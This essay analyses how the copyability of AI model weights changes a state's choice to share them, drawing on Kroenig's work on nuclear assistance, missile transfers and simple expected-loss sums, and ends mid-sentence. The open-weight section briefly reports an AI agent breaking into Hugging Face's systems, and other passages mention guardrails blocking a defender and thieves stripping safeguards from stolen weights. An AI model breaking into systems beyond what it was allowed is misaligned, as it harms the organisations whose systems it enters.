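# How the copyability of AI model weights changes a state's decision to share them

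## What is handed over when AI model weights are shared

A state that shares a trained AI model with an ally still has the model, because it sends a copy of a file. Sharing materiel, meaning physical military equipment such as missiles, spare parts and centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium), leaves the giver with less. For example, a state that ships 100 missiles to an ally has 100 fewer for its own forces. A state that shares a model can still lose exclusivity, the advantage it had because others lacked the same capability.

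It isn't obvious whether copyability makes a government more or less willing to share model weights. Sharing them looks easy because the giver keeps its own copy. But the recipient can also copy the file, as can a thief, and the giver has no reliable way of taking it back. Unlike an ally that returns a borrowed missile, an ally that returns a drive full of model weights may still have a copy, and the giver would find it very hard to prove that it doesn't.

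### The file and its cost

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, generates text through a long series of calculations. Software converts the user's text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them through many layers to calculate a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers the software multiplies by. Anyone with the weights, ordinary software and suitable chips can run the model.

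The developer sets the weights through training. They start at more or less random values. The training software has the model predict the next word of some text, measures how wrong the prediction was, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of words, and further rounds of training then teach the model to follow instructions and work through problems. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions from it. It reads the weights without changing them, so the model does not degrade with use.

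Nearly all of the cost is therefore in creating the first copy. *The classified frontier* (2026), from the newsletter Exponential View, puts a frontier training run at billions of dollars of compute (the chips and the computing work they do), with hundreds of thousands of processors running for months, but gives no source. If the first unit costs F to create and each further unit costs c, then N units cost F + (N − 1)c. For a missile, c covers a motor, a warhead, a guidance system and a place on a production line, while for a weights file it covers a storage drive and a little electricity. If training cost $1 billion and the drive costs $200, the second copy costs one five-millionth as much as the first. The argument doesn't depend on the exact training cost, since even at $10 million the second copy would cost one fifty-thousandth as much as the first.

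Developers of the leading closed models mostly don't publish their parameter counts, so this estimate assumes 2 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. That is 16 trillion bits, which would take about 27 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second, or about four and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second. Storing each parameter in two bytes, which is also common, doubles the file size and the transfer times. A real transfer would probably take somewhat longer because these times assume full line speed, but it would still take far less time than the months needed to build and ship a consignment of weapons.

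### Non-rival and excludable

Economists distinguish two properties of goods that discussions of AI often conflate. A good is non-rival if one party can use it without leaving less of it for others. It is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. A missile is rival because only one army can fire it, and excludable because it can be locked in a depot. A radio broadcast is non-rival, and it is also non-excludable because anyone with a receiver can listen. Encrypted satellite television is non-rival too, but it is excludable because the company can block people who haven't paid.

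Model weights are non-rival, meaning that one user's access takes nothing from another's, and no treaty or security measure can change this. Whether they are excludable depends on how well they are being kept secret, which can change within hours.

Restricting access to model weights depends on every holder. If a state gives a weights file to five allies and one of them publishes it, or loses it to a thief who does, the other four can no longer restrict access, however well they guard their copies. A missile theft from one ally's depot is serious, but it doesn't make missiles available to everyone who wants them, and the missiles in the other depots remain as scarce as before. Copying a weights file also leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing afterwards, as it would be if a missile were stolen.

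People are trying to steal such files. In *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, the Washington think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies) describes unreleased weights and training data as high-value targets, and cites FBI warnings that China and other states are going after American AI firms. CSIS worries in particular about frontier AI work inside the national laboratories, the US government's research centres, because a break-in aimed at a company's model could also turn up information related to nuclear weapons. Wherever a copy is kept, an intruder looking for it might also find that site's other secrets.

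Non-rival military knowledge is older than AI. A state that explains the design of an atomic bomb to an ally still knows the design. Geoff Fairchild, a deputy director of the AI office at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which built the first atomic bombs, contrasted nuclear weapons with AI in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an April 2026 Vox report by Joshua Keating. He said that in the early nuclear years only a handful of people had the knowledge, and governments could also tightly control uranium and plutonium, whereas much of the work in AI happens in the open. A further difference, which Fairchild didn't mention, is that a weights file is much closer to a finished product than a bomb design is. Its holder needs only the machines to run it, while someone with a bomb design still has to obtain the plutonium and build the weapon.

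### Four ways to share a model

A government can let an ally benefit from a model without sending the file. It gives up least by sharing only outputs. It runs the model on its own machines and hands over results, such as a translation of an intercepted message or a list of flaws in the software that runs a port. It also chooses the questions and decides which answers to pass on. The recipient has no access to the model and learns fairly little about what else it can do.

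With hosted access, the recipient sends its own questions to the model over a network while the weights stay on the provider's computers. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, launched such a service in May 2026. Researchers at Oak Ridge, Los Alamos, Lawrence Berkeley and Lawrence Livermore sign in with their home institution's credentials and use models that run on Argonne's hardware (Jamison, 2026, *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community*). Anyone can download the main models on the list (Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS), so the purpose probably isn't secrecy, but hosting a secret model would work the same way. A host can log requests, refuse some of them, cap their number, and end access by closing an account. It has more trouble preventing distillation, in which a user trains another model on the answers and so gains part of the original's abilities.

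A giver that installs the weights file at the recipient's own site gives up much more. The best-known case is a company's transfer to its own government. In January 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to put an o-series reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. On 28 August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 on a classified network, as a shared resource for the country's three nuclear weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (December 2025) also confirms the deployment.

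Neither organisation describes in these statements how the weights got there. Vox reports that in May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3. Keating visited the laboratory in January 2026, but he doesn't attribute this account to a named person, so it rests on his reporting alone.

It is not entirely clear why the file was carried by hand. *The classified frontier* says this was because nobody can download a model onto a classified system that has no connection to the internet. That doesn't quite fit the dates in Vox, which puts the delivery in May and the move to a secure network in August, with a period of broader scientific use in between. The laboratory says only that the move came "earlier this year". Vox also describes the laboratory's computers as a closed system, cut off from the wider internet,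 and that may have been reason enough in May. Or OpenAI may have preferred not to send what was then its leading reasoning model over a network.

OpenAI kept its own copy of o3, so it could go on selling the model to ordinary customers while weapons scientists in New Mexico used another copy, and neither group got less of it. But OpenAI has less control over the laboratory's copy. Because that copy runs on a closed system, OpenAI presumably can't read the scientists' questions or switch the model off remotely, as it can for a ChatGPT customer. A contract can forbid the laboratory to copy the file or pass it on, but OpenAI still relies on the laboratory to keep its word and keep thieves out. A nuclear weapons laboratory is about as well guarded as any recipient could be, but anyone who installed the same file with a foreign government would be relying on that government's guards and future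 intentions.

Open-weight release goes furthest: the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The developer no longer chooses the recipients and can't reverse the release, because deleting the original download page doesn't affect copies on other people's machines. Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited* reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, discovered that an AI agent had broken into its systems. When the safety guardrails of leading American models blocked its attempts to analyse the attack, Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model whose MIT licence permits unrestricted commercial use and requires no registration. Open release helped a defender in this case, but an attacker can download the same file on the same terms, and the developer can't stop them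 by closing an account.

### What the file leaves out

A recipient of model weights still needs chips to run them, and needs more than the weights to do anything beyond running them. The weights carried to Los Alamos in briefcases were useful because the laboratory already had Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper superchips by the laboratory's count. Chips, unlike weights, are rival, meaning that one group's use of them limits another's. Vox reports that when the laboratory moved Venado to the secure network for weapons research, a number of scientific projects that had been using the machine were cut off. Another copy of o3 would have cost almost nothing, but those projects would have needed another supercomputer to run it. The laboratory planned two new supercomputers partly because it needed to serve both kinds of work.

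The file doesn't contain the training data either. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*, the three weapons laboratories deliberately used this separation to build a prototype of a shared model. They used federated learning, a way of training on data that stays in separate places. Each laboratory trained the model on its own data, then software exchanged the updated weights and averaged them into a single model, which the laboratories used to start the next round. The datasets stayed at their own sites. Sharing weights can still reveal some training data, because language models can memorise passages of their training text and repeat them. Although the three laboratories belong to one government agency, the arrangement required a signed memorandum on how to manage the data and transfer the weights.

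Missing training data matters most to a recipient that wants a different model from the one it got. The recipient can't reconstruct the original training set from the weights, so it can't repeat the original training with improvements. If it has specialised data of its own, it can train the weights further and get a model that suits it better, which hosted access may not allow. The project's lead, Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia, said that commercial language models often fall short on the laboratories' specialised questions because the relevant data has never left the laboratories.

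Some training code is public. The laboratories used Nvidia's NVFlare and Meta's Torchtitan, which are both open-source. But a leading developer keeps its training recipe private, such as the mixture of data, the order of the training stages, and the many settings its engineers found through trial and error. The final weights are the result of this recipe, but a recipient can learn very little from them about how to reproduce it.

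The file also comes without staff. For its work with the Pentagon, OpenAI promises engineers with security clearances to help the government on site, and says cleared safety and alignment researchers will also be involved. Like a missile, an engineer sent to one customer isn't available to another, and engineers take their knowledge with them when the posting ends. Los Alamos has plenty of scientists, but Aric Hagberg, who leads its computational sciences division, told Vox that in AI "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here". The laboratory can run o3 for as long as its machines last, but the people who know how to build a successor mostly work for the AI companies.

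## How states decided whether to share missiles and centrifuges

Governments had to decide whether to share dangerous technology long before AI, and scholars have studied their choices most closely for nuclear weapons. In *Exporting the Bomb* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig asked why any state would help another country towards a bomb. He argued that states did so mostly for strategic reasons, such as making trouble for a rival, and seldom for money. He later turned the article into a book, which he summarised in a talk published by the Cato Institute under the same title (2010).

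### What counts as help with a bomb

Kroenig defines his term "sensitive nuclear assistance" in a companion article, *Importing the Bomb* (2009). A state gives such assistance if it helps design or build a nuclear weapon, hands over a significant amount of weapons-grade fissile material, or helps build a plant that can make that material. Fissile material is the uranium or plutonium whose splitting atoms release a bomb's energy. An enrichment plant produces weapons-grade uranium, usually with centrifuges, which separate out the lighter atoms a bomb needs. A reprocessing plant extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel.

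Kroenig's theory covers centrifuges and warhead designs. It leaves out ordinary reactors, uranium mining, scientific exchanges, bombers and ballistic missiles, so it doesn't cover the conventional arms that states give each other far more often.

Kroenig's data on suppliers cover 1951 to 2000. According to IGERT's *Understanding Why Nuclear States Provide Sensitive Nuclear Assistance*, an account from the American graduate programme that supported his doctoral research, the possible suppliers were the nuclear-armed states and those that had mastered parts of the nuclear fuel cycle. The possible recipients were all the states without nuclear weapons. Kroenig counted a transfer only if at least two sources confirmed it, and his final list has six suppliers and twelve recipients. France helped five of the twelve (Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan and Egypt), while the United States doesn't appear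 as a supplier. Only Israel, Pakistan and Libya received a weapon design, though many people suspect that Pakistan also gave one to Iran and North Korea.

### The three conditions

Kroenig's theory starts from the idea that a new nuclear state is a bigger problem for strong countries than for weak ones. He counts a country as strong if it could invade the new nuclear state with ground troops. The United States could invade Iran, for example, and most countries couldn't. If Iran got a bomb, the United States would lose much of its ability to invade or threaten invasion. It might also get pulled into regional crises, it would have to devote diplomatic and intelligence effort to Iran, and countries with their own bombs would depend less on its protection. A country that could never have invaded Iran would lose none of this, and it may even gain if an Iranian bomb constrains a stronger rival.

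A state should be less willing to give nuclear help to a country that it could otherwise invade. It should be more willing when the two share an enemy, because the recipient's bomb constrains that enemy. It should be less willing if it relies on a superpower for its security. Superpowers have interests everywhere, so they try to stop nuclear transfers everywhere, and a state under a superpower's protection has a lot to lose by angering it.

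In his statistical tests, Kroenig found that the supplier's strategic situation mattered most and found no support for economic explanations. Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008), a summary for general readers, adds that states which had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to supply help. IGERT's slightly looser account of the economic result is that money had a small influence, but states didn't sell for profit where the sale would undermine their own security. Kroenig also notes that recipients often got large amounts of sensitive technology for little or nothing, which counts against a profit motive.

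Kroenig also measured how much the help was worth to the recipient. He used a Cox proportional hazards model, which treats each state without the bomb as having some risk of acquiring it in a given year, and assumes that each factor multiplies that risk:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline risk, x is 1 for a state that has received sensitive assistance and 0 for one that hasn't, and β measures the effect of the assistance. Controlling for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade, Kroenig estimated β at 2.093. Since exp(2.093) is about 8.1, assistance was associated with roughly eight times the risk. Among states that already had a weapons programme, the estimate was 1.478, which corresponds to about 4.4 times the risk.

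The data are thin, however. Only nine states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received this kind of help. The main estimate has a standard error of 0.641, so its 95% interval runs from about 2.3 to about 28 times the risk. Kroenig got similar results when he dropped each of these three states in turn, and a larger effect when he compared recipients only with similar states. But Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler claim, in the summary of their replication data for *Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation*, that adding broader measures of what each state could do for itself overturns the finding. If they're right, suppliers may have picked countries that were likely to succeed anyway.

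### France and Israel

In 1958, Israel's nuclear programme consisted of an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. Over the next seven years, France built Israel a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let its observers attend French nuclear tests. According to Kroenig, Israel could assemble its first weapon by 1967.

France had no prospect of invading Israel, so an Israeli bomb took no military option away from it. The two countries also shared an enemy in Gamal Abdel Nasser, the president of Egypt, whose meddling in Algeria worried the French while they were fighting to keep it. Washington, by contrast, turned down Israeli requests for help and tried to stop the French from providing it, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, a summary of a talk by Kroenig. A 1963 American intelligence estimate warned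 that a regional clash might escalate into one between the superpowers. France wasn't a superpower, so it would not have been a party to a superpower clash.

The condition about superpower pressure fits less well. France belonged to NATO, and American forces helped to protect it from the Soviet Union, so it had reason to avoid angering the United States. But it was building its own bomb, which it first tested in 1960, and was already moving away from American leadership. Perhaps that was enough to make the pressure bearable. It's also hard to tell how much of the help was a single national decision, since President Charles de Gaulle tried to end the government's involvement in 1960 but French companies continued the construction.

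### Was it really the state that decided?

Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy who reviewed the book, thought Kroenig's theory worked very well for France and Israel, where open archives show who made the decisions and why. He was much less convinced by the case of Pakistan, where the central figure was Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who built up the country's enrichment programme and then ran an international network that sold centrifuges and weapon designs to other countries. Wellerstein objected that Kroenig treats each state as a single decision-maker. A sum too small to matter to Pakistan's economy could still be very attractive to the people arranging the sale, and national income data wouldn't show this. Kroenig calls his model "probabilistic", but Wellerstein found it hard to see what that meant for any actual decision.

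Kroenig's closest reply is that Khan was carrying out policy. In his Wilson Center talk, he said that Khan had the government's acquiescence and support, and that senior officials wanted to disadvantage the United States by arming its enemies. David Albright, a former weapons inspector who wrote a book on the network, agreed only in part when he appeared with Kroenig at the Carnegie Endowment. According to Carnegie (2010), Albright thought that the centrifuge transfers to North Korea had some high-level support, but that the government had not approved the transfers to Libya or most of those to Iran. Pakistan denies authorising any of the transfers, and neither it nor Khan has offered proof.

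If Albright is right about Libya, one of the three weapon-design transfers Kroenig counts was a leak by insiders, and is evidence of how well Pakistan guarded its secrets rather than of what it wanted. One doubtful case matters a good deal in a list of only twelve recipients. Kroenig also leaves out Britain's part in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, although Wellerstein points out that the United States more or less accepted that this work would lead to a British bomb. Soviet help to China also seems odd, because the Soviet Union was a superpower that could have invaded its neighbour, even though both countries saw the United States as an enemy.

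The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann disputes the line between sensitive and ordinary help. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), he analysed more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in them, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the odds. The line is hard to draw at Dimona, where Kroenig's definition of sensitive assistance covers the plant that separated the plutonium but not the reactor that made it.

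Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence*, and at the Carnegie event that year Kroenig argued that helping with an ordinary power reactor is much less of a threat than supplying a weapon design or an enrichment plant. Miller (2017) later gave him some support in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. Miller accepts that civil programmes make a state technically more able to build a bomb, but thinks that their political effects make it less likely to do so. One such effect is that outsiders are more likely to notice a secret weapons programme if it runs alongside a civil one.

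The two sides are fairly close on motives. Fuhrmann, in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, argues that states give civil nuclear help for strategic reasons too. They do it to strengthen allies, to win over the enemies of their enemies and, if they are democracies, to support other democracies. But the argument about civil help seems to me more important for AI, because a general-purpose model is closer to a civil reactor than to a warhead design.

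### How scarcity restrained the giver

A state that wants to help with physical equipment also has to work out what it can spare. By April 2022, some seven weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, the United States had committed about 7,000 Javelin shoulder-fired anti-tank missiles to Ukraine. The Pentagon doesn't publish its stocks, but Mark Cancian of CSIS estimated from production figures that this was about a third of the US Javelin stock. Replacing them would take seven years at the recent purchase rate of roughly 1,000 a year, although the factory could build them faster.

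At the start of July 2025, the Pentagon paused some shipments to Ukraine, including interceptors for the Patriot air-defence system, amid worries that American stocks had run too low. Within a week, President Trump said the United States would send more weapons. NBC News reported that a military analysis had found the aid wouldn't endanger American readiness, so low stocks may not have been the only reason for the pause. But scarcity gave officials who were reluctant to share weapons a defensible reason to wait. It also forces a government to choose which partners to supply first, because an interceptor sent to Ukraine can't go to Israel or Taiwan.

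Outsiders can also count physical equipment and sometimes intercept it. According to Carnegie, Khan offered Iran 2,000 centrifuges in 1987, but Iran bought only a few, and in the 1990s he sold Libya a plant of 6,000 centrifuges. In October 2003, Western governments had the ship BBC China diverted to an Italian port, where officials removed containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later, and American aircraft flew much of the equipment out.

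A supplier that controls the spare parts keeps some influence over equipment it no longer owns. The United States sold Iran 79 F-14 fighters in the 1970s and cut off the spare parts after the 1979 revolution. Iran kept some of the jets flying by stripping others and buying parts on the black market, so the cutoff weakened the fleet without grounding it.

A centrifuge programme depends on skilled people even more than on parts. The metal cylinders spin at about 300 metres per second, roughly the speed of sound, and inexperienced engineers often can't stop them from spinning out of control. Kroenig reports that when China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working. Much of their knowledge came from experience, and Pakistan couldn't have got it from drawings alone. From 1981 to 1991, Iraq spent many billions of dollars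 trying one enrichment method after another and never got a bomb.

### The part that could already be copied

Some nuclear technology was information. Khan began by stealing centrifuge know-how from the Dutch programme he worked in. In the 1980s, China supplied Pakistan with a bomb design and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. Pakistan could use the uranium only once, but Pakistan and anyone else who got a copy of the design could use it repeatedly.

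Libya got a weapon design from Khan's network and surrendered it after giving up its programme. In February 2004, the Washington Post reported that some of the papers were in Chinese and that investigators had traced the design to a Chinese warhead of the 1960s. China had chosen to help Pakistan build a bomb as a counterweight to India. About twenty years later, its design was found in Libya, though there is no sign that China ever chose to help Libya build one.

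The next designs to surface were digital. Swiss investigators found them among the computer files of Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer who had worked with Khan's network, and his sons Urs and Marco, who had also worked with it. Albright wrote in 2008 that some of the designs were for a smaller and more advanced warhead than Libya's that could fit on a ballistic missile. In November 2007 the Swiss government ordered the files destroyed, but in 2009 it announced that copies of some of the documents had turned up in the prosecutors' own archive. The government had failed to keep track of every copy in its own offices, so it had little hope of finding any that Khan's associates might have kept in other countries.

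### Why a design was not a bomb

None of these leaks gave anyone a working weapon by itself, because a bomb also needs nuclear material, which a drawing doesn't provide. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, estimates that a first bomb would take roughly 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Libya had a design and a large order of centrifuges, but it still hadn't produced any weapons-grade uranium when it gave up its weapons program.

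More than 80% of the Manhattan Project's budget went to the sites that made uranium and plutonium, and about 4% went to design and assembly at Los Alamos, according to *Atomic Audit*, a 1998 history of American nuclear spending edited by Stephen Schwartz. A good design still saved a recipient years of work, and Kroenig cites the view that Pakistan would have had great difficulty producing one if China had not supplied it. But the recipient still had to make the uranium or plutonium, which was the most expensive part and required large plants that inspectors could look for and enemies could bomb, as Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981.

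Governments could take some comfort when a warhead design leaked, because whoever obtained it still needed weapons-grade uranium, which nobody sells for ordinary civilian purposes. That comfort mostly doesn't apply to leaked AI weights, because the file already contains the result of training, which is the expensive part. The holder still needs chips, but a few servers can run one copy of the model, and companies sell such servers for ordinary civilian use.

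Someone who obtains a model's weights may still face physical obstacles, depending on what they want the model for. If they use it to help design a weapon, they still have to find the materials, build the weapon and test it, much as Libya did. If they want to break into computer networks, the model's output is already software, and there may be no physical step left for anyone to detect or block.

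The nuclear record has another limit as a guide to AI. Kroenig's theory depends on a few bombs being enough to deter a much stronger country from invading. Nobody has shown that a capable AI model can do this. If it can't, a strong state has less to fear from a weaker friend that gets one. The United States, which is missing from Kroenig's list of nuclear suppliers, has armed dozens of countries with conventional missiles. Its officials could reasonably disagree about whether sharing model weights is more like sharing nuclear technology or conventional missiles.

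## How free copying changes the sharing decision

Officials who compare a model to a centrifuge and officials who compare it to a missile disagree partly about quantities, so it helps to write the quantities down. A government gains by sharing a technology with a recipient if

A − c − E − pH > 0

Here A is the giver's gain from a stronger recipient, such as an ally that can handle more of its own defence, and c is the cost of the materiel the giver hands over. E is the edge the giver loses over the recipient, which matters if the two might one day fall out. The technology may also reach a third party if the recipient sells it, leaks it or lets it be stolen. The chance of this is p, and H is the giver's loss if it happens. The sum treats a state as one decision-maker, as Kroenig's theory does, so an insider like Khan who sells on his own account appears only as a higher p.

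### The same sum for missiles and weights

The numbers below are invented and in arbitrary units. Suppose a shipment of missiles is worth 50 to the giver if it goes to strengthen an ally, and 30 if it stays in the giver's own depots. The ally is a close one, so E is zero. There is a 20% chance that the missiles end up with someone else, in which case the giver loses 10.

50 − 30 − 0.2 × 10 = 18

The giver should send the missiles even if they are certain to end up in the wrong hands, because the sum would still come to 10. But if the giver's own stocks ran so low that the missiles were worth more than 48 at home, it should keep them.

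With model weights, c is close to zero, but a leak causes a far larger loss. We assume a loss of 300 and keep the other numbers unchanged.

50 − 0 − 0.2 × 300 = −10

The giver should now withhold the weights, even though it would give up almost nothing by sharing them. It would break even if pH equaled 50, which corresponds to a leak chance of about 17%. The decision depends on how far the giver trusts the recipient's security and intentions, whereas for missiles it depended on what the giver could spare.

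H is much larger for weights than for missiles because one leaked copy can supply everyone with the chips to run it, whereas stolen missiles supply only the thief. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, draws a similar contrast with the cheap drones used in Ukraine, which spread to both sides but still needed factories, operators and maintenance. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a rival that stole a model's weights could erase years of technological advantage, and that a thief could remove the safeguards and redistribute the model at scale. H therefore includes both the giver's lost lead and the damage that others might do with the model.

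Nobody has a good estimate of p. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025, so there is no track record to base a rate on. The report also cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, so it would be rash to assume that p is tiny. Two officials who agreed on everything else could still reach opposite conclusions, and neither could easily show that the other was wrong. If one puts p at 15%, the sum comes to +5, and if the other puts it at 20%, it comes to −10.

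### What a leak adds

H should count only what a leak adds to what would have happened anyway. For example, if the giver's own copy also has a 20% chance of leaking, a leak from the ally makes a difference only in the other 80% of cases. The expected loss from sharing then falls from 60 to 48, and the sum becomes +2. So a government with poor security has less reason to withhold a model from its allies, although it would do better to fix its security.

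A rival might also get a comparable model another way. Commey separates sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies that can steal, distil or build a substitute, from opportunistic ones that mostly can't. If a state already has an equivalent model, withholding the weights from it achieves little. But opportunistic attackers with no other source gain almost the full capability when a model leaks. Suppose 200 of the 300 in H comes from what a rival state would do with the weights, and 100 from what criminals and small armed groups would do. If the rival already has an equally good model, H falls to 100 and the sum becomes 50 − 20 = +30. H tends to shrink as rivals catch up.

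Commey studies a different question, whether releasing a model to the public makes society better off, but the results show how much this kind of calculation depends on its assumptions. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model under the developer's control was the best policy in 7.7% of the combinations when the assumptions could vary only a little, and in 32.3% when they could vary a lot. The sums in this section are no more robust. They show which quantities matter, but a government would need real estimates before it could act on the totals.

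### Adding recipients

A state with one ally usually has others that want the same thing. A 2025 proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), imagines a US-led partnership that would transfer a frontier model to a licensed company or agency in each participating country, or else give users there access over a network. If there are n recipients and each has the same chance p of leaking the file, the total is

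nA − H(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that none of them leaks it, so 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that at least one does. The giver loses H only once, because a second leak adds little when everyone can already get the file. With the same invented numbers as before, the totals are:

| Recipients | Gain | Chance of a leak | Expected loss | Loss added by the last recipient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
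| 1 | 50 | 20% | 60 | 60 | −10 |
| 2 | 100 | 36% | 108 | 48 | −8 |
| 3 | 150 | 49% | 146.4 | 38.4 | +3.6 |
| 4 | 200 | 59% | 177.1 | 30.7 | +22.9 |
| 5 | 250 | 67% | 201.7 | 24.6 | +48.3 |

Each recipient brings the same gain but adds less risk than the one before. The fifth ally's carelessness matters only if the first four have all kept the file safe, which has about a 41% chance of happening. The fifth ally therefore adds an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.41 × 300, or about 25, compared with 60 for the first.

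This pushes the giver towards sharing with all suitable allies or none. If there are only one or two, it should share with none, because either total is below the zero it gets by withholding. If there are three or more, it should share with all of them. Sharing missiles has the opposite effect, because each shipment leaves the giver with fewer, so c rises and the next ally becomes harder to supply.

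With five allies, the giver gains on balance even though it expects a leak about two times in three, which is a little alarming. With more than six, the gains would exceed 300, and sharing would be worthwhile even if a leak were certain. Publishing the weights for anyone to download would then also be better than withholding them, although careful sharing would still be better than either.

### When wide sharing stops paying

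The table depends on several assumptions, some weaker than others. One is that leaks are independent, meaning that one ally's leak doesn't change the chance that another ally leaks. Commey makes a similar assumption about how different groups obtain a model, and leaves out leaks by selected recipients.

Wide sharing looks better if the allies have a weakness in common. Suppose they all use the same security software, so that a thief who can break into one can break into all of them. The chance of a leak then stays at 20% however many allies receive the weights, and the total is already +40 with two. The result is worse if each new recipient is more likely to leak than the last, as will probably happen if a government shares with its most trusted allies first. If the five allies' leak chances are 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, the total for all five is about −30.

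The gains probably aren't equal either. A government's closest military partner may do far more with a model than its fifth-closest. If the gains are 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10, they add up to 150, but the net total for five recipients is about −52. Every additional ally lowers the net total because its gain is smaller than the risk it adds. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) uses the same probability formula for conspiracies in Britain's health service. In that paper, members beyond the necessary minimum bring no gain, so conspirators recruit as few people as they can. A group of allies whose later members contribute little has a similar reason to stay small.

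The table also sets E at zero. If the giver loses an edge worth 20 over each recipient, it needs nine recipients before the total turns positive. If the edge is worth 50 or more, which is plausible when the recipients are potential rivals, no number of recipients makes the total positive.

The most doubtful assumption is that the giver keeps its gains after a leak. This may be true if an ally uses the model to translate documents or run its hospitals, but not if the point of sharing was to put the ally ahead of an enemy who then gets the same file. Suppose a leak wipes out all the allies' gains and also causes the giver a loss of 300. The total is then −20 for one recipient, −44 for two and about −120 for five, so the loss grows with each added ally. The case for sharing widely is therefore fairly good when the giver wants its allies to be more capable in absolute terms, but poor when it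 wants them to be more capable than a rival.

### Aiming a file

That distinction matters for Kroenig's theory, which holds that states share nuclear technology largely to constrain a common enemy. A state can direct physical equipment against an enemy by choosing who receives it. The reactor France built at Dimona constrained Egypt because it was in Israel and Egypt could not simply copy it. Even if an enemy captures some of an ally's missiles, the ally can still use the rest against it. But if model weights leak, the enemy can have exactly what the ally has. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says that published weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges". The comparison with encryption is a good one because once both sides have the software, it protects an enemy's messages as well as an ally's.

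A state can still tailor a model to its ally to some extent, for example by training it to defend the particular networks the ally uses. That version would be less useful to anyone else. An enemy that already has a better model gains nothing from a leaked one, but in that case sharing only helps the ally catch up with the enemy.

Copying also changes the part of the theory about power. Kroenig argues that states hesitate to help a country they could otherwise invade, which corresponds to a large E in the sum. A state that supplies centrifuges mostly has to worry about the country that receives them. Sharing weights means considering every country and armed group that might end up with a copy, and much of the worry therefore moves from E to H. This is worst for a superpower, because it has something to lose wherever the file ends up.

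A weaker state may care much less about a leak. In his Cato talk, Kroenig used the same reasoning to explain why Russia and China, which had less to fear from an Iranian bomb, were reluctant to help the United States over Iran's nuclear programme. A weaker state might put H at 50 instead of 300, so the expected harm from the same 20% chance of a leak would be only 10. A state that wants a stronger rival to lose its lead could even see a leak as a gain, but only if it was confident that its own neighbours wouldn't make good use of the file.

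Copying's effect on superpower pressure, the other influence in Kroenig's theory, is harder to judge. A superpower has more reason to stop a transfer of weights but is less likely to find out in time. Western governments could divert a ship full of centrifuge parts, but weights can be sent as a file, with no cargo to intercept. If several allies hold the same weights and a copy appears online, the superpower may not know which ally to punish unless each copy carries a traceable mark.

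A state without a protector also has no fear of losing one to discourage it from sharing. Good Authority quotes Kroenig's warning that North Korea might supply nuclear technology partly because the Soviet collapse had left it without a superpower patron to offend. The same would apply to a state that had a model worth sharing but no patron, and the model file would be easier to deliver than a reactor.

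### Getting paid to withhold

A government can sometimes earn more by keeping a weapon than by selling it. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) works out when this happens. Its leading example is Ukraine, which had 176 intercontinental missiles on its soil after the Soviet Union broke up. Some countries wanted to buy weapons or nuclear material. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but badly wanted nobody else to have them. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons. By the paper's account, it received $350 million in American economic aid in 1994 and another $350 million towards dismantling them, while Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of debt.

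In the paper's model, a seller has one weapon that it can sell to one buyer. Each state i would gain πᵢ by owning it, and its ownership would cost each other state j an amount αᵢⱼ. The seller announces in advance what it will do if everyone pays what it asks and what it will do if somebody refuses. A state that refuses faces a sale to whichever buyer it fears most. The most the seller can earn is roughly

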